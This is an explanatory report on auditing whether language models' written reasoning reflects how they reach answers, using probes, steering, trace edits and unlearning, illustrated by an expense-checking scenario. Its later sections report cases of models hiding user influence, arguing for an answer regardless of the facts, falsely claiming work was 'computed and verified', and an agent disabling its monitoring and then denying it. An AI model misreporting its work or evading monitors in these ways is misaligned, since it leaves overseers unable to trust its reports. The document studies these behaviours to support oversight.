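If removing an earlier remark about the employee's seniority makes the expense checker much less likely to approve, even though its stated argument doesn't need the remark, the measure detects an undeclared dependence. This addresses part of the redundancy problem, because the measure compares the model with the structure of its argument and doesn't require every sentence to matter. But both probabilities are computed with the question present. If the checker decides directly from the claim and ignores its reasoning, the two probabilities are equal, so the measure is zero and misses that the reasoning wasn't used.

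### When the edit changes the mechanism

An edit may also change how the model uses its reasoning. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, investigated this at Brown University by having GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, add pairs of three-digit numbers. For 204 + 443, the reasoning runs:

- 204 + 400 = 604
- 604 + 40 = 644
- 644 + 3 = 647

The researchers prepared 256 traces in this format with different numbers, then changed a digit and checked what the model wrote next. In the sum 111 + 435, for example, they changed "511 + 30 =" to "611 + 30 =". The model would continue with 641 if it used the written numbers, but could still write 541 if it got the result another way. Across the five places they tested, the model gave the result that followed from the edit 39.3% of the time on average. Even when it only had to copy the final total, it copied the altered total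 about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

They then let the model continue freely and classified 60 of the continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong total in 3.3%. In another 10.0%, it added an odd step that brought it back to the right answer, such as rewriting 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. In the remaining 13.3%, it reasoned with the error but still gave the correct total. A test based only on the final answer would not distinguish these last two groups from the open corrections.

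To test whether the edit itself had changed the model's behaviour, Kang and colleagues recorded how the model attended to earlier text while solving other, unedited problems, and imposed those attention patterns on the edited ones. At the second addition step, the model gave the result implied by the edit 73.3% of the time, compared with 21.1% when it could adjust its attention freely. With patterns from other edited problems, the figure was 14.7%, so imposing a fixed pattern did not alone cause the increase.

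The model seems to have relied less on the altered number because it was out of place. An ordinary text edit would therefore make the model look less dependent on its reasoning than it was before the edit. Kang and colleagues found similar but mostly weaker patterns at a few other steps, and studied only simple addition. Imposing an attention pattern is also an intervention, so it may create some of the dependence it reveals.

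Text edits can also overstate how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. In the lookup task described earlier, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane changed the internal activations at a step without changing its visible text. Qwen3-4B's answer changed as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with 88.2% when they edited the text. The difference was largest on the shortest chains, at about 20 percentage points. Part of the difference may reflect the limits of the internal method, since applying it to the underlying fact in the prompt changed only 83% of answers. But a model can also use an edited word even if it had not used the original word in that way. An auditor who can edit only the expense checker's text can't tell whether the result is too low, as in the addition task, or too high.

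## Reading the model's internal activations

An auditor with a copy of the model can examine the computation that leads from the claim to the decision. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called *activations*. The claim can affect the model's next word only through these numbers. The auditor can search them for signs of the decision before the model writes it, or change them and see what the model writes instead.

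### How a probe works

A probe, or small classifier, predicts some fact from the activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use one of the simplest kinds, called a difference of means. To build one for the expense checker, the auditor records the activations x for many claims, always at the same layer and the same position, such as the last token before the first field. The auditor averages x over the claims that the checker went on to approve, does the same for those it rejected, and subtracts:

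w = μ(approved) − μ(rejected)

The vector w is a direction that leads from typical rejections to typical approvals. The score for a new claim is the cosine of the angle between its activations and w:

score = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

Suppose each list held only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for approvals and (1, 2) for rejections. Then w = (2, −1). A new claim with activations (2, 1) scores 3/5 = 0.6, which points to approval, and one with (1, 3) scores about −0.14, which points to rejection.

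The auditor tests the probe on claims not used to compute w. A common measure is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen approved claim scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The probe can have a high AUC before the first field even if the checker hasn't decided yet, because the checker may have registered the four facts separately without combining them. A probe that adds up the four signals will give its highest scores to claims with four yeses, which are exactly the claims the rule approves, so the probe would have done the combining. To check for this, the auditor can compare the probe's scores for rejected claims with one "no" and rejected claims with three. If the activations hold a decision, the two groups should score about the same. If they hold only the separate facts, the claims with one "no" should score much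 closer to the approvals.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes/no question. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from a short logic puzzle. The probe read the activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", before the model had written anything. For each model and task, the researchers used 500 questions to compute w and 500 others to test it.

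They also took 50 correct answers per model and task and replaced the reasoning, either with dots or with a version that GPT-5 had altered to support the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
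| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logic puzzles, where written reasoning helped most. For example, reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on them from 65.4% to 89.6%. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out these answers while they write. That fits the differences between tasks, but of the five models, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic puzzles, and its answers were still the easiest for the probe to predict.

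A low AUC doesn't show that a model needs its reasoning, either. Two of the Qwen models kept all 50 of their logic answers when the researchers removed the reasoning, although the probe's AUC for them was only about 0.7. Either those models could produce the answer at the last moment without the written steps, or they already held it in a form that this simple probe could not read.

### Information the model may not use

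A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use in its decision. The expense checker's activations probably encode the employee's name, because the model has just read it, so a probe could find the name even if the checker treats every employee alike.

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked Gemma-2-9B to supply the next closing bracket in a sequence. A probe recovered the number of open brackets with 82.0% accuracy, but the model's own answers were right 0.0% of the time. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model had the relevant structure but failed to use it.

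The example is weaker than it looks. Each written step stated the number of open brackets, and the probe read the activations at the end of that step, so it may only have picked up a number already in the text. The number of open brackets also doesn't determine which kind to close. A model guessing among a few kinds of bracket would sometimes be right, so a score of exactly zero suggests the software may have misread the answers.

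### Steering

To find out whether a direction matters to the answer, an auditor can push the model along it, a method called *steering*. Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at one layer, at every token after the prompt:

x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". Tests covered values of up to 20 in each direction, but strong pushes often made the output unreadable and ended the test early.

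Any large enough disturbance can change a model's answers by disrupting its computation, and a model that answers yes/no questions at random as a result will change about half its answers. The researchers therefore pushed the activations the same distance in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers than the random pushes did in every combination of model and task. The difference was greatest for the largest model in each family, mainly because random pushes changed fewer of its answers.

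Steering also changed the reasoning. Asked about Lionel Messi, the unsteered model correctly described him as a footballer and rejected a statement about him taking a basketball shot. When the researchers steered it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and accepted the statement. They call this *confabulation*, because the model invented a premise that supported the new answer. In other cases the premises stayed true but the answer no longer followed from them. One model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

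GPT-5-mini classified a random sample of 200 responses in which steering had produced a wrong answer. It labeled 47 as confabulations, 40 as having true premises but an unsupported conclusion, and 108 as having both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow. The last group suggests that steering often damaged the reasoning as well as redirecting it. When GPT-5-mini classified the same 200 responses again, it gave the same label 81.5% of the time.

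The experiment can't show whether the models had committed to an answer beforehand, because the push continued while they wrote the answer and may have influenced that one word. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the push before the answer.

That change would make a useful test of the expense checker. The auditor takes a claim without the manager's approval and pushes the model towards "approve" only while it writes the fields. If "manager approved" changes to "yes", something tied to the coming decision can alter the fields, as would happen if the checker filled in its form to suit a verdict. But the direction used to push the model may represent something broader, such as "this claim looks in order", and affect how the model reads the file. Cox and colleagues think their directions represented general concepts like "impossible" more than a particular answer.

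They also tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 for anachronisms and considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes, even for anachronisms. The model may depend more on what it writes, as Cox and colleagues suggest, or this kind of steering may be too crude for it. Either way, an auditor who had run only the probe would have overestimated how much the anachronism direction affected the model's answers.

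### Following the answer through a long trace

Reasoning models may write for pages, so an auditor also wants to know at what point in the reasoning the model's answer becomes readable from its activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this using DeepSeek-R1 671B and GPT-OSS 120B. They gave the models four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps of reasoning.

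At each point in the reasoning, they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the reasoning short and forced the model to choose an option.
- Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it seemed to favour, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no indication.

An ordinary linear probe, which read one token at a time, predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers on the recall questions with 31.85% accuracy, not much better than guessing. Boppana and colleagues reached 87.98% with an *attention probe*, which learns which tokens matter and pools the activations across all the text so far. Most individual tokens in a long trace apparently carry little information about the answer. Cox and colleagues' simpler probe had an easier task because it always read the same position and only had to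 separate "yes" from "no".

A more powerful probe is also more likely to work out the answer by itself from facts in the activations. To rule this out, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This is a weak control, because no probe could learn anything from random labels that would help it with new questions. The similar pattern in forced answers is more reassuring, because those answers come from the model itself.

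On recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text reader could name an answer. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning "performative". They measure it by how much faster the reader's accuracy rises over the trace than the probe's does. If the probe's accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.95 while the reader's rose from 0.25 to 0.95, the gap would be roughly 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. They found these gaps:

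| Model and questions | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, the gap almost disappeared for DeepSeek-R1 but fell by only about half for GPT-OSS, so the text may still lag behind the answer inside the model even when the question is hard.

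Because the measure compares rates of improvement, it can be zero even if the reader stays 30 points behind the probe. DeepSeek-R1's 0.012 therefore doesn't mean that the text revealed everything the probe could detect. The gap also depends on the reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told it to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, and a reader that guessed sooner might have narrowed the gap.

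### A first guess or a fixed answer

A checker can lean towards approval before it fills in the form and still follow the company's procedure. An experienced clerk also forms an impression on opening a claim, then checks the receipt, date, amount and approval. If all four are in order, the clerk approves the claim, as they expected to. The clerk has failed to follow the procedure only if they would have approved the claim regardless of what they found.

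A probe alone can't distinguish these cases. In Cox and colleagues' results, probes could read the early answer almost perfectly for both anachronisms and social acceptability. But misleading reasoning overturned more than half of the anachronism answers in every model, compared with at most 38% of the social acceptability answers.

Boppana and colleagues describe two traces from DeepSeek-R1 that show the same difference. In the first, the question was what "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence in the answer was over 90% from the first step and didn't change, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In the second, the question was what a line of Python 3 would output. The model first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90%. At step 38 the model's text mentioned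 the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. An auditor who stopped reading when the probe reached 90% would have recorded an answer that the model later abandoned.

Changes of mind in the text were generally more common when the probe's confidence was lower. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on recall questions, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it. Those traces contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or corrections per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. But the probe sometimes shifted before the text did and sometimes after, depending on the model, the questions and the thresholds the researchers chose.

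For many recall questions, the rest of the reasoning wasn't needed to get the answer. Taking the probe's answer as soon as it reached 95% confidence would have kept 97% of DeepSeek-R1's accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. Like cutting reasoning short, this doesn't show that the later steps served no purpose.

For the expense checker, a claim is informative when the early reading conflicts with the rule. Suppose the probe indicates "approve" before the first field, but the manager never approved the bill. If the checker enters "no" and rejects the claim, the field has overridden the first guess, and the procedure has worked. If it enters "yes", the first guess may have shaped the field. The auditor can also edit a field and see whether the checker keeps its original decision more often when the early reading was confident. If it does, that would be much better evidence of a fixed answer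 than a high AUC.

### Tracing a computation

A probe tests for one fact at a time, which the auditor has to choose in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried instead to map how Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, computed its next word from a prompt.

Researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model with 30 million *features*. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas, and only a few are active at once. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output. They kept the most important links in a diagram called an *attribution graph*. The graph describes the imitation, so they tested it by suppressing or activating the same features in the original model.

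When the prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The intermediate step therefore affected the answer, even though a shortcut was available. An auditor would want the same kind of evidence that "manager approved" affected the expense checker's decision.

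In the best-known example, a model was asked for 36 + 59 and answered 95. It used two internal paths in parallel. One estimated the total as near 92, and the other computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining them gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens.

The explanation is partly right, since one path did combine the final digits, but the researchers found no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain sums from people's written explanations, and separately learned to do sums. The model gave this explanation after a one-word answer, so the example shows that an explanation given afterwards can be false, but not that the model would ignore working it had written out beforehand.

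Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. When the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed it working from the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another problem, it had to multiply cos(23423) by 5. It couldn't calculate the cosine, and the user suggested that the answer was 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the value of the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its reasoning to reach the new one. An auditor could have run that last check without reading the model's activations, but the graph showed which step used the suggestion.

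Tracing is too laborious for routine audits. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needed a few hours to understand a graph, even for prompts of tens of words. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it could show that the hotel chain's name contributed to "approve", but not why the model attended to the name when it should have been reading the fields.

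### Removing concepts and swapping activations

Two papers from autumn 2026 intervene on internals more systematically. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer each question twice, once directly and once after reasoning. They used features much like those in attribution graphs to identify the concepts active at the answer in both runs. They then removed these shared concepts from the direct run and measured how far the probability of the answer fell:

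Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared concepts removed)

Removing the shared concepts usually had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost none. But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted the size of the effect. An above-median overlap raised the chance of an above-median effect only from about 50% to 54%. An auditor who found the same concepts behind the reasoning and the direct answer would still have to remove them to learn how much they mattered. In a worked example about Chinese folk art, some of the important concepts did not appear in the written reasoning.

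Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as evidence of faithful reasoning, and it is evidence that the reasoning and the direct answer rest on the same grounds. But a model could also produce a large Δp if it settled its answer first and then wrote an honest justification that had no effect on the decision, because the same concepts would be active in both runs.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) examines how an unacknowledged influence reaches a model's reasoning. Two small reasoning models judged whether the narrator of an anecdote was in the wrong. In half of the runs, the prompt added that the user thought the narrator was in the wrong but was curious about the model's view. This lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma 4 model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. A keyword search followed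 by manual checking found that the Gemma model acknowledged the suggestion in at least 4 of 500 responses, and the DeepSeek model in at least 113.

The researchers then held a response fixed and compared the probabilities the model gave to each next word with and without the suggestion in the prompt. To find where the difference arose, they used *activation patching*, which copies activations at chosen tokens from one run into the other. They patched the closing question, which the model reads just after the suggestion, and "filler" tokens such as line breaks and, for the DeepSeek model, punctuation. Patching these tokens removed 16.2% of the difference for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times more than patching the same number of random tokens.

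More than 80% of the difference remained, so these tokens account for only part of it. In the expense checker's record, a remark from the finance director could likewise influence the decision partly through the punctuation between the fields, where a reader would see no sign of it. The changes Im and colleagues could see in the text were often small, such as whether the model was more likely to use "guilt" or "suspicious" to describe the author's feelings.

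### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a sentence from a model's reasoning doesn't delete what the model knows. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore changed the model's weights. Their method has five stages:

1. Have the model write its reasoning and answer a multiple-choice question.
2. Split the reasoning into steps.
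3. Briefly train a copy of the model to make one step less likely, while keeping its other outputs close to the original.
4. Ask the altered copy for its answer directly, without any reasoning.
5. Start again from the original model for the next step.

If unlearning a step changes the model's answer, the knowledge behind that step probably supported the answer. The researchers tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters and report that unlearning a key step often changed the answer. The steps that mattered most by this measure were often not the ones human readers found plausible.

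The unlearning must remove the step without damaging everything else. For Llama-3-8B on one set of science questions, it reduced the probability of the target steps by 43.2% on average and left 98.3% of the answers to other questions unchanged. Tutek and colleagues regard their score as a lower bound on faithfulness. The answer may stay the same because the unlearning failed, because the model had another valid way to reach it, or because the step didn't matter.

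The main score can also produce false positives, because it counts a chain of reasoning as faithful if unlearning any one step changes the answer. If each round of training has a 1.7% chance of changing an unrelated answer, and these accidents are independent, a ten-step chain has about a 16% chance of passing by accident. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) proposes scoring the chain by the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. If two steps out of ten change it, the chain scores 0.2 instead of passing, so a single accident counts for less.

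The method applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning, as *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out. This excludes cases where the written steps changed the result. The method also suits questions about general knowledge better than the expense checker, whose facts come from the claim it is checking. The model's weights contain no record that a particular manager approved a particular bill, so there is nothing to unlearn. The original method also leaves out steps with too few meaningful words, as does *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026), so a field that contains only "yes" would probably be skipped.

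### What the auditor needs

All of these methods require access to the model's activations, and unlearning also requires permission to change its weights. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has both, but one that uses a vendor's model through an ordinary text interface would have to ask the vendor to run the tests.

Probes also need labelled examples. If the probe predicts the checker's own decision, the records already contain the labels. But if most rejected claims lacked a receipt, the probe may learn to detect missing receipts instead of rejections. As with regressions, claims that vary each fact independently work better. A probe for a particular fact, such as whether the manager approved the bill, needs claims for which someone has checked that fact.

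Finally, the probe has to work on claims unlike those it was trained on. When Boppana and colleagues moved their probes from recall questions to hard science questions without retraining, accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87.98% to 67.77%. Part of that drop is expected because the model often had no settled answer early in a hard question. The transferred probe for GPT-OSS reached only 50.74% and was overconfident. An auditor who trains a probe on routine hotel bills should test it again before relying on it for conference fees, and again whenever the company changes the model.

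## Cases in which structured traces misled their readers

Most people who rely on a model's trace can't read the model's activations or edit what it wrote. A manager who opens the expense checker's record sees four fields and a decision, or a paragraph of reasoning, and has to judge the decision from that. Researchers and AI companies have documented cases where such a reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion. They usually found the problem by comparing the trace with something outside it, such as a second run or the program the model claimed to have used.

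### A reason the trace left out

A reader who finds no fault in an explanation is likely to assume that it includes whatever decided the answer. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie, in *Correct but Incomplete*, tested that assumption on six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models answered school science questions, arithmetic word problems and yes/no questions about facts, and wrote out their reasoning before each answer. They then answered the same questions with the correct answer added to the prompt and presented as the user's own guess.

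The researchers looked at questions that a model got wrong without the guess and right with it. In the arithmetic problem they use as an illustration, the answer changed but the reasoning looked the same as before and did not mention the guess. They took 30 such cases from each model and read the reasoning by hand. Their published percentages work out to these totals:

| What the reasoning did | Cases out of 180 |
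|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's guess | 7 |
| Left out the guess and gave a valid derivation of the answer | 87 |
| Left out the guess and was incoherent, irrelevant or wrong | 86 |

A careful reader could have rejected the last group, but the 87 valid derivations would have passed any inspection of the text. The researchers found the omission only because they had also asked each question without the guess.

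Such an omission matters even when the decision is right. Suppose the expense checker misreads a date and rejects a hotel claim that was filed after 17 days. The employee resubmits it with the note "I make this 17 days", and the checker approves it. The four fields in its record are true, but none mentions the note. Readers of the record can't tell that the checker took the figure from the employee, and it may later approve a claim filed after 41 days because another employee wrote "17 days" on it.

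Richards and colleagues conclude that the valid derivations did not produce the answers, but their experiment doesn't establish this. A model may have written a better derivation because of the guess, then taken its answer from that derivation. They would have had to edit the reasoning to find out.

Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to what the guess said. Without the user's guess, the six models scored between 10% and 43.5% on the yes/no questions, where picking at random would get about half right. They probably often failed to give a clear yes or no, and the guess may have shown them what form of answer to use. The largest gain, from 17% to 75% for Mistral 8B, was on these questions. Adding an irrelevant sentence to some prompts would have been a useful control. Richards and colleagues claim only that correct but incomplete traces exist, not that they are common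 in ordinary use. One of the researchers classified all 180 traces.

Larger and newer models also leave users' suggestions out of their written reasoning. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, the safety report published with the model, describes an example. When the user suggested an answer to a moral question, GPT-5.5 frequently wrote that the suggestion had influenced it, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol more often reasoned about the question without acknowledging any influence. Much of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. On health questions in which a patient proposed a diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Sol was more open about the influence than GPT-5.5, so neither model was consistently more open.

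### Good arguments that contradict each other

A trace can be convincing until the reader sees another one from the same model. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat. The model explained that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the Southern Hemisphere, and correctly answered "no". When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it argued that places on different continents are not south of one another in any meaningful sense, and answered "no" again. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time.

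Someone who saw only the second argument might have thought it pedantic but defensible. The two arguments together show that the model relied on hemispheres only when they supported "no".

Arcuschin and colleagues made this comparison for 4,834 pairs of questions on subjects such as the release dates of films and the lengths of books. Fifteen models answered each question ten times. The researchers flagged a pair if it met three conditions:

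- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Across all questions of that type, its answers leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- On the question it did worse on, the correct answer went against that lean.

These conditions help separate bias from ignorance. A model that wrongly placed the Ajay River in Patagonia would get both questions wrong, and a model that guessed would usually do about equally well on each. Neither model would normally show a 50-point difference between the two.

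Some of the results were:

| Model | Flagged pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 1,024 tokens of thinking | 0.04% |

These models are now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest, but the high ones are still good evidence that a model can argue for one answer regardless of the facts. The low ones are harder to interpret because Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, which is more than the flagged share in any of the last four rows. Ambiguity had a large effect on earlier results. The abstract of an earlier version of *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* gave rates of 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1 and 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, before the researchers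 had finished filtering out ambiguous questions.

Claude's 0.04% also partly reflects how often it left questions unanswered. With 1,024 tokens of thinking, it gave no clear answer in at least one of ten attempts on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that figure fell to 6.5%, and the share of flagged pairs rose slightly. On some questions it had previously left unanswered, citing a lack of information, it now invented reasons for a yes or a no.

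The main findings held for the six models tested when Arcuschin and colleagues compared the latitudes of places at nearly the same longitude, and the longitudes of places at nearly the same latitude. This check addressed the possibility, raised by the Ajay River example, that the models had only misinterpreted "south of" for distant places. Training models to please users does not fully explain the pattern either, because Llama 3.1 70B, which had no such training, had more flagged pairs (3.25%) than the instruction-trained Llama 3.3 70B (2.09%).

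It is less clear whether the models chose an answer before looking for an argument. The order of the names may have affected which facts a model recalled, and its answer may then have followed from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues examined this in the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs. In a median of 18% of those pairs, the model used the same facts both times but argued differently, which a difference in recall can't explain. In a median of 52%, only the facts changed, as when a model gave the same film two different release dates.

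Arcuschin and colleagues also see signs of motivated reasoning in this larger group, because the models gave the right value for one question and a wrong value for its reverse. But a pair was flagged only if the answers were mostly right on one question and mostly wrong on the other, so this pattern would appear whatever the cause. Their probes detected part of the bias before the reasoning began, which is better evidence that the answer came first.

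An auditor can run a similar test on the expense checker without editing a trace or reading any activations. The auditor asks the checker in one run whether the $180 hotel bill is under the $200 limit, and in another whether it is over. If the checker answers no both times, the answers reveal a fault that neither explanation shows on its own.

### Work the model never did

Traces include claims about what the model did as well as arguments, and a reader may have no reason to doubt those claims. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a case in which the model edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been "computed and verified". According to OpenAI's monitoring system, the model knew that this was false. When someone challenged the claim, the model found that its script set the result to the known target value, and that the integral it claimed to have evaluated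 had never produced that result.

Rerunning the script would have printed the same value, so somebody had to read the code to find the problem. The expense checker could mislead a reviewer in the same way by running a program that set the number of days to 17 without subtracting the two dates. The log would show that the program ran, and the figure would be right for this claim.

A false report may also appear in only one part of a model's output. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks with unreliable tools and on impossible coding tasks. In the cases missed by a monitor that read only the model's reasoning, the model had recognised that its tools were unavailable. It often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to disclose the problem, but its final response could still present unverified work as complete. Reading only the reasoning or only the final response could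 therefore have misled an auditor.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that the next model made fewer false claims of this kind. OpenAI gave both models coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading statements about completed actions, tool access, verification and work in progress. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a task normally needed a search tool and the tool was missing, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge this in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran these tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent such behaviour, so the results don't show how often users encounter it.

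OpenAI also simulated how the two models would respond to 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's responses for the milder kinds of misbehaviour, which often involve overstating confidence or success, compared with 19.46% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But the monitor judged the models by their reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. This may account for some of the improvement.

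A model can also make false statements about the safeguards meant to detect them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed a program's monitoring integration and then told the user it had not.

One possible remedy is to train models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduces an early method for doing this. An auditor could use these confessions to decide where to look. But the model also writes the confessions, so the absence of one would not prove that the work was sound.

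### Why an orderly trace persuades

Richards and colleagues compare reading a trace with marking an exam. Examiners judge a student's general ability from a few worked problems, assuming the student found the answers by the steps shown. Someone who assumes the same about a model will expect it to handle the next problem in the same way. That expectation can be wrong. Gemini used hemispheres properly in one answer about the Ajay River but abandoned them when the question was reversed.

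An orderly layout adds little evidence that the model followed its procedure, because developers can train a model to produce one, as the ReFIne experiment showed. Some entries also discourage readers from checking whether they are true. A reader who sees "verified" beside an equation, or "manager approved: yes" in an expense record, may reasonably think that the check has already been made.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's reasoning can sway AI judges too, even when the agent's actions stay the same.

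These experiments don't measure how often people accept wrong decisions because of a trace. In Richards and colleagues' sample, every final answer was correct, and the person who read the reasoning knew about the added guess. A direct test would give reviewers both right and wrong decisions, and show the traces to only some of the reviewers.

The result should report the two kinds of decision separately. Suppose reviewers assess 100 expense decisions, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

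| Reviewers see | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision alone | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 82 |
| The decision and its trace | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |

In these invented figures, the traces lead reviewers to accept six more right decisions and six more wrong ones, so they appear to make no difference overall. A company mainly worried about wrongful payments would be better off without the traces.

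### Errors the answer hid

A trace can also expose a fault that a correct answer conceals. Arcuschin and colleagues had six models solve problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, and examined the reasoning behind the correct answers. One problem asks for which positive integers n there are positive integers a, b and c such that

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, correctly answered that n = 1 is the only value that works. For n = 2, it tried a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which do not work. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for n = 2 or above, but its trace contains no such examination.

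A proof has to rule out every other value of n. If n = 2, a, b and c must all be multiples of 3. If n is 3 or more, all three must be even. Dividing them by 3 or by 2 gives a smaller solution of the same equation, which can be divided again in the same way, and positive integers can't keep shrinking forever.

A program that graded only the final answer would have given Claude full credit. Anyone who checks the step can see the gap in the trace, although the trace's confident wording might reassure someone who only skims it.

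The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking answer eight yes/no questions about each important step, then reviewed the flagged responses by hand. In all three model families, a smaller share of the thinking model's correct answers contained an unjustified leap than of the non-thinking model's. These leaps seemed more likely on certain problems. When the models solved the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% in the original experiment. The samples were fairly small because there were 215 problems and the researchers excluded each model's wrong answers.

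OpenAI's monitoring results also support reading the reasoning. In tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models, monitors given a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only its actions or final outputs. They also tended to do better when the reasoning was longer.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that reasoning is often more useful for discounting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. At the expense company, a reviewer who finds a false date in the checker's reasoning can sensibly reject the decision or send it back. But the reviewer still needs other evidence before relying on a decision just because its reasoning has no visible fault.

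In the Putnam case, a reader could find the fault in the text. In the others, the decisive fact was somewhere else:

| What the reader saw | What the reader could not see | What revealed it |
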